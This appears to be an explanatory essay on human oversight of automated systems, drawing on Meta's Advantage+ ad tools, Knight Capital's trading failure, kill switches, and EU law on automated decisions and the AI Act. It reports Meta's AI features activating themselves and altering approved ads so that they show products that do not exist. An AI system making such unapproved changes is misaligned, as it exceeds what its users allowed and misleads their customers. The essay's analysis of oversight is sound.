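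Meta mainly argues that automation works better for most advertisers. When it launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022, it reported that in 15 controlled tests they had a 12% lower cost per purchase than advertisers' usual campaigns. For a retailer that had been spending $20 on advertising per purchase, the cost would fall to $17.60, and a $100,000 budget would bring in about 5,700 purchases instead of 5,000. Sales lost because of a strange picture in an ad would have to be large to cancel that gain.

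Individual firms report gains as well. AdExchanger's *Meta might be right about AI ad spend* reports that ObjectsHQ, a furniture seller, had a 60% higher return from campaigns in which Meta's AI varied the text than from its other campaigns, though the campaigns may have differed in more than the text. The agency Hawke Media puts 60% to 70% of its Meta spending through Advantage+, mainly for choosing audiences and dividing budgets, but complains that the tools favour low-quality placements. Another marketer told Marketing Brew that Meta's targeting and budget tools had helped but that its picture and text tools consistently did worse than his own. The evidence for automation is therefore stronger for decisions that advertisers cannot see than for the visible ones that cause complaints.

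Purchase figures also overstate an ad's effect, because some people who see it would have bought the product anyway. PPC Land cites a study that found Advantage+ caused only 17% of the sales Meta's reports credited to it. At that rate, a reported cost of $17.60 per sale would mean about $104 for each additional sale. Purchase figures for older kinds of campaign have the same flaw, so this does not prove that Advantage+ is worse. Neither kind of figure accounts for the harm done when an ad shows customers a product that does not exist.

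### Why agencies struggle to check

Some agencies run hundreds or thousands of ads at once and have to inspect the settings each time, as the Korean broadcaster SBS's *제품·모델 멋대로 바꾸는 메타 AI 광고 도구…광고주들 "황당"* reports. An executive at the agency Deutsch compared looking for newly activated features to Whac-A-Mole. The number of ads is growing because Meta's newer software rewards variety. Aaron Edwards of The Charles Group told Marketing Brew that one client's request came to 1,000 pictures and texts once his team had planned it for different audiences.

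Checking a sample is quicker, but it works only for common errors. The table gives the chance that a random check of a very large account finds no altered ads.

| Ads checked | If 0.1% are altered | If 1% are altered | If 5% are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% | almost 0% |

A sample of 300 ads would very probably reveal a bug that affected 1% of the account's ads, but it would usually miss a single ad with an absurd bicycle. Repeated checks can also miss changes in an ad that varies from viewer to viewer. If 5% of showings use an altered version, a buyer who looks at the ad 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing only the original.

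Meta's programming interface shows whether a campaign has Advantage+ status, so an agency could use software to compare that record every night with the settings its client approved. This would catch a change in the budget, audience or placement settings but not an altered picture. PPC Land found no documented way to lock an image against changes, although advertisers can ban particular words from AI-written text. Meta provides a report that compares the results of AI-made versions with those of the originals, but it helps only after the public has seen both.

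Customers are often the only people left to catch errors. They noticed the ones at Snag and REI because the pictures in the ads looked ridiculous. A subtler change, such as a coat shown in a slightly different green, might lead only to a few more returns, which nobody would connect with the ad.

### Limits that hold until a person arrives

Knight's staff needed a control that worked within seconds, and REI's staff needed one that worked while they were busy with other things. Automatic limits can do both if they act on the specific fault.

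A spending cap stops a campaign's ads once they have spent a set amount, until the next day or until somebody raises the cap. It limits the loss whatever the cause, but it cannot detect a bad ad that stays within budget. An agency with many campaigns also needs a cap on its total spending, because a fault that affects 200 campaigns capped at $500 a day each can waste $100,000 in a day. The platform may also remove the control. Rijo notes that Meta's new campaign structure has no equivalent of the cap that used to limit spending on a firm's existing customers.

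A limit on price changes applies when software proposes a price too far from a reference, such as yesterday's price. The system then charges the nearest permitted price or holds the change for a person to review. Small errors can still add up. With a limit of 10% a day, a faulty system can almost double a price in a week, so a firm also needs a limit measured from an older price. The daily limit also delays justified changes in abnormal conditions. If a supplier suddenly doubled its charges, a shop would need eight days to double its own prices.

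Knight's own price limit restricted orders to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. Even if it had covered them, it would have let through any number of orders within that range.

Pre-trade checks cover quantity as well as price. The software rejects an order before it reaches the exchange if the order is too large, seems to repeat an earlier one or would take the firm past its financial limit. A limit on the size of single orders would not have helped at Knight, where the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight needed to keep a running total of the router's orders, or compare the orders going into the router with those coming out. Its existing checks came earlier in the chain, so nothing checked the orders the router sent out.

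The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. Knight's positions reached $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so a stop at $2 million might have reduced the loss to around $140,000, plus the cost of any orders already sent. The limit might also have halted trading on days when nothing was wrong, which is a reason to test its level beforehand.

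In 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the US market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block duplicate orders, orders with mistaken prices or sizes, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule leaves each broker to choose appropriate limits, so a careless firm can set them too high.

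Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013). The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. The rule does not mention a kill switch by name, but *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, includes such a control among the lessons for other brokers.

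Exchanges impose trading halts on everyone. In the United States, trading in a large company's shares normally pauses for five minutes if the price reaches the edge of a band, typically 5% either side of its recent average, and stays there for 15 seconds. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops the whole market for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, so halts are one of the few limits discussed here that have been tested in abnormal conditions. They triggered as intended, but these cases don't establish how far prices would have fallen without them.

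A trading halt gives people time to think, but it does not fix the software. If one stock is halted, a faulty order router can keep trading every other stock and resume trading the halted one when the pause ends. Halts may also speed up a fall if investors rush to sell before one begins. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, closed its markets early on two of the first four trading days, and then suspended the rule. Many people blamed the early closures on such a rush, though share prices were already under pressure.

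A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and usually blocks new ones. A person can trigger it, or software can trigger it when losses or order numbers pass a limit. In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue they use. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so they can stop one source without stopping the rest.

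A manual kill switch doesn't help if nobody decides to use it. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but they spent the time on diagnosis. The European regulation addresses this by also requiring the system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions, until an authorised member of staff restarts it. Real-time monitoring must also raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, whereas Knight's emails went unread for an hour and a half. These requirements would suit a fault like Knight's well, although a firm could still set the repeat limit too high to help.

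Advertisers have a weaker kind of kill switch. They can pause a campaign at once, but to switch off just the AI features, they must find every setting, and the settings must stay off.

### When is it safe to stop?

The value of any of these limits depends on what happens after the system stops. If a shop's ad campaign earns $1,000 a day after advertising costs, a false alarm that pauses it for a day costs about $1,000, or more during a big sale. Because a pause costs so little and is easy to reverse, an advertiser can set a sensitive trigger and accept many false alarms. An even better fallback for a retailer like REI would be to keep the campaign running with the original photograph.

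A trading firm cannot stop so cleanly, because cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Knight's loss came from positions it still had to close. A kill switch can also create a new risk. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and plans to sell a matching contract to protect itself against a fall in their price. If the switch cancels the sale after the purchase has gone through, a 2% fall costs the firm $200,000. A trading firm therefore needs staff or separate software to deal with unfinished trades. Its customers also need another way to trade, since Knight's router alone handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares.

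A driverless car can create a hazard by stopping. During San Francisco's power cut, a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A driverless car's fallback should move it out of the junction and to the side of the road before it stops, so the car must still be able to steer, detect its surroundings and assess traffic after part of its system has failed. If it can't, frequent false alarms are also dangerous because they stop the car in traffic, so designers can't simply choose the most sensitive trigger for the fallback.

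Firms also need to test their fallbacks, because a fallback that rarely runs can fail without anyone noticing. Knight's staff fell back on old code that included a function nobody had tested since its counter moved in 2005. Even a fallback that passes a test on a normal day may not work in abnormal conditions. A grocer might plan to repeat last week's orders whenever its forecasting software stops. That would work after a computer fault in an ordinary week, but in the first week of a lockdown, last week's orders could be as wrong as the forecast.

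## Who has the authority to intervene, and who answers for the result?

An operator who notices that a system is failing may be unable or afraid to intervene. The operator needs permission from the organisation, as well as usable controls, information and time. The operator also needs protection from blame when a reasonable intervention turns out to be unnecessary.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, identified 12 false assumptions about human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). Two concern the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over control if it meets others. The other ten concern operators and how they work with the system. The EDPS illustrates most of the assumptions with a real case. These cases show how oversight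 fails but do not measure how often it fails.

### Permission, means and protection

The people overseeing a system may not have the authority to change it, though organisations often assume they do. When England cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades from schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Ministers had that power, and after public protests they abandoned the algorithm's grades within days of the A-level results.

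Permission to override a system is of little use without the means to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were officially free to override the software, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and the way the software presented its results made them hard to check. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. These managers were unlikely to protect an adviser who overrode the software.

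The system's explanations do not always supply the missing information. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

Fear of blame can stop an operator who has both the permission and the means to intervene. The flower wholesaler's manager, for example, should cancel an order if the chance of a ban on gatherings is above 17%. If the chance is 20%, cancelling is the right decision, yet four times out of five there will be no ban and the firm will have lost $2,000. A firm that reprimands the manager after each of those losses is punishing good decisions. If a reprimand for a needless cancellation is nine times as bad for the manager as the blame for a loss caused by following the software, the manager will cancel only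 when the chance of a ban is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. Between 17% and 90%, the manager will let the order go through, against the firm's interest.

The firm can prevent this by judging an override on what the operator knew at the time, which is a good reason to record the operator's estimate before the outcome is known. The same protection should cover a reasonable decision not to intervene. Otherwise operators may override just to be safe, as some judges seem to do when they detain low-risk defendants.

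Performance targets can discourage intervention even without a threat of blame. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) compared tax records with welfare claims and sent debt notices where they differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many approved them without checking because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An organisation that expects its operators to protect customers therefore has to make that part of their job.

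### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

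Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm might avoid it by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines under which human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

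The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also includes in its list the belief that a supervised decision cannot be an automated one. Police in Durham, in northern England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but often followed the rating. Where operators rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were acting alone. The document offers this as good practice and does not aim to interpret the law.

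The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what people overseeing high-risk systems must be able to do under the EU's AI Act. These systems are mainly those used for certain sensitive purposes or as safety components of regulated products. The supplier must design each system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, detect unexpected performance and interpret its output. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should remain aware of automation bias too, though awareness alone has done little to prevent it in experiments.

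The organisation that uses the system has a matching duty. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act therefore addresses whether operators have the authority and means to intervene, but it does little to protect them from blame unless a court reads "support" to include such protection.

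None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. The new dates, set out in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), are:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
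| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market on the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities face further requirements. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit-scoring model from 2026 for years without meeting Article 14. The lender also has a reason to patch an old model in a crisis instead of redesigning it. The listed uses do not include software that orders stock or bids for ordinary advertising.

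### What the law leaves open in a crisis

Article 14 requires overseers to be able to deal with anomalies, but neither law defines an abnormal period, sets an error rate at which a system must stop, or gives a general rule for how many overseers are enough. Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

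The lack of a staffing rule matters most when many people ask for a review at once. Suppose a lender's software refuses 200 applicants a day, and 10% of them demand a human review that takes half an hour. Two reviewers working eight hours each can handle 32 reviews a day, more than the 20 requested. In a recession, refusals rise to 500 a day and 40% of those applicants demand a review, so 200 requests arrive each day and the backlog grows by 168. After 20 working days, 3,360 people are waiting, and the next applicant to ask will wait 105 working days, or about five months.

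The GDPR generally requires a reply to such requests within one month, or three if they are complex or numerous, so the lender would eventually break the law. But the lender could not have learned from Article 22 beforehand that two reviewers were too few. The two laws regulate whether a person can intervene, and a firm can comply on an ordinary day with a team that would be overwhelmed in a crisis.

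The AI Act also leaves each organisation to decide who may suspend a system. British bank supervisors expect a senior body to approve important adjustments to models. That approval process suits quarterly accounts but would have been too slow for Knight Capital. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only when staff wanted to reject a mandatory investigation, which made the riskier choice harder. A firm could apply the same principle where stopping a system is safe and easy to reverse, by letting anyone on duty press the stop button but allowing only a senior manager to restart the system or keep it off for long.

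### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can recognise and correct a system's mistakes, whereas research suggests that people mostly cannot do so reliably. An agency can then defend a flawed algorithm on the grounds that an official has the final say. If the algorithm does harm, the agency can blame that official instead of the people who chose the software.

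Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and the evidence.

Good evidence supports his factual premise. Most of the judges in the bail study did worse than the software when they overruled it, and physicians accepted advice from a broken AI system. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which EDPS cites, sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its suppliers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

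The best reply to Green is that no evidence gathered in advance can cover conditions that nobody foresaw. Suppose an agency had shown in 2019 that its benefits software was accurate and needed no supervision. By April 2020, that evidence would have been out of date, and the agency would have needed someone with the power to stop the software. Defenders of oversight can add that people sometimes correct the software's errors, as Allegheny's staff did with some cases that were scored too low. Many failures on the Supervisor's list also came from too little time, training or permission, all of which an organisation can provide.

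Part of Green's argument still holds after this reply. Suspending a system in an emergency is a different job from catching errors case by case, and an agency can justify the emergency role without pretending that the routine checks work. It can also test how well people perform both roles. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with more resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. An agency would need a trial with a faulty system to find out whether anyone presses the stop button, since a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

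The remaining disagreement is about what to do when no such test exists. Green would have the agency wait, while a defender of oversight might let it go ahead under supervision. Waiting seems right for software that can cut off someone's benefits or keep them in jail, because the harm is severe and hard to undo. Waiting would be excessive for a shop's stock forecast, but Green's proposal applies only to governments.

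### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, as EDPS explains. The term reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with little warning, and they stalled the aircraft. Blaming only the pilots leaves out how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when the speed sensors failed.

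The idea does not mean that every operator is blameless. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She was able to brake and was there to do so, so she deserved some of the blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's term fits this outcome to the extent that only the driver was held criminally responsible.

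The person closest to a failure does not always get the blame. At Knight Capital, a technician made the initial mistake, but the SEC fined the company. The concept is therefore more useful for guiding investigators than for predicting who will be blamed. Investigators can ask whether the operator had the permission, information and time to prevent the harm, and who was responsible for providing them.

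### Meta's terms for AI-altered ads

In October 2026 Meta was preparing new commercial terms with a section on AI features. The draft warned that these features may make mistakes and, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026), made customers "solely responsible" for the features and their output. The trade magazine Adweek found that this responsibility extended to changes made by features Meta itself had switched on. Meta planned to introduce the terms on 30 October and to treat continued use of its products as acceptance.

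Meta's new commercial terms have not taken effect. On 23 October Meta postponed them to 20 November, as CNA's *Meta to delay new commercial terms criticised by publishers, advertisers* reported, and in early November it put them on hold. The older terms still apply, and they make advertisers responsible for checking AI-generated content that they use or post, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). The new terms would have made advertisers responsible whether or not they had chosen to use the AI feature.

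The financial change might have been smaller than it sounds. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, points out that advertisers already had to cover Meta for third-party claims. Meta had already capped its own liability at $100 or the fees the advertiser had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater.

Advertisers object that they would be held responsible for changes they neither requested nor saw. The bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made, after an account update had opted the company in to a generative feature. Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing told Gray (2026), in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, that Meta could apply new features to existing ads. An agency that had checked every setting at launch would have to check again. National Law Review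 adds that Meta builds and controls the model, while the customer has the least insight into how it behaves.

Meta again responds that advertisers can opt out of its AI features. It also says the new terms consolidate existing ones, according to Digiday's *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers’ collective pushback*.

Whether the advertiser is a moral crumple zone depends on whether the buyer approved the change. A buyer who approved the altered picture had control over it. If Meta altered the ad after approval, the buyer was allowed to object but lacked the means, because nothing prompted a second look. The draft terms treated both cases alike, which would have made the advertiser in the second case a fairly clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone. Unlike a safety driver or a junior official, an advertiser is a paying business that can take its money elsewhere,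 but few retailers can easily do without Facebook and Instagram.

A shopper who feels cheated by an ad will complain to the brand, regardless of the brand's contract with Meta. Brie Read of Snag told Marketing Brew that a brand whose ad shows something unreal is "effectively scamming the customer". A fairer contract would make Meta responsible for changes it makes without the advertiser's approval, which would also give Meta a reason to ask first. Meta expects to discuss revised terms in early 2027, according to its *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026). It attributes the pause to concerns from publishers and others about its web crawlers, so the section on AI features could return unchanged.
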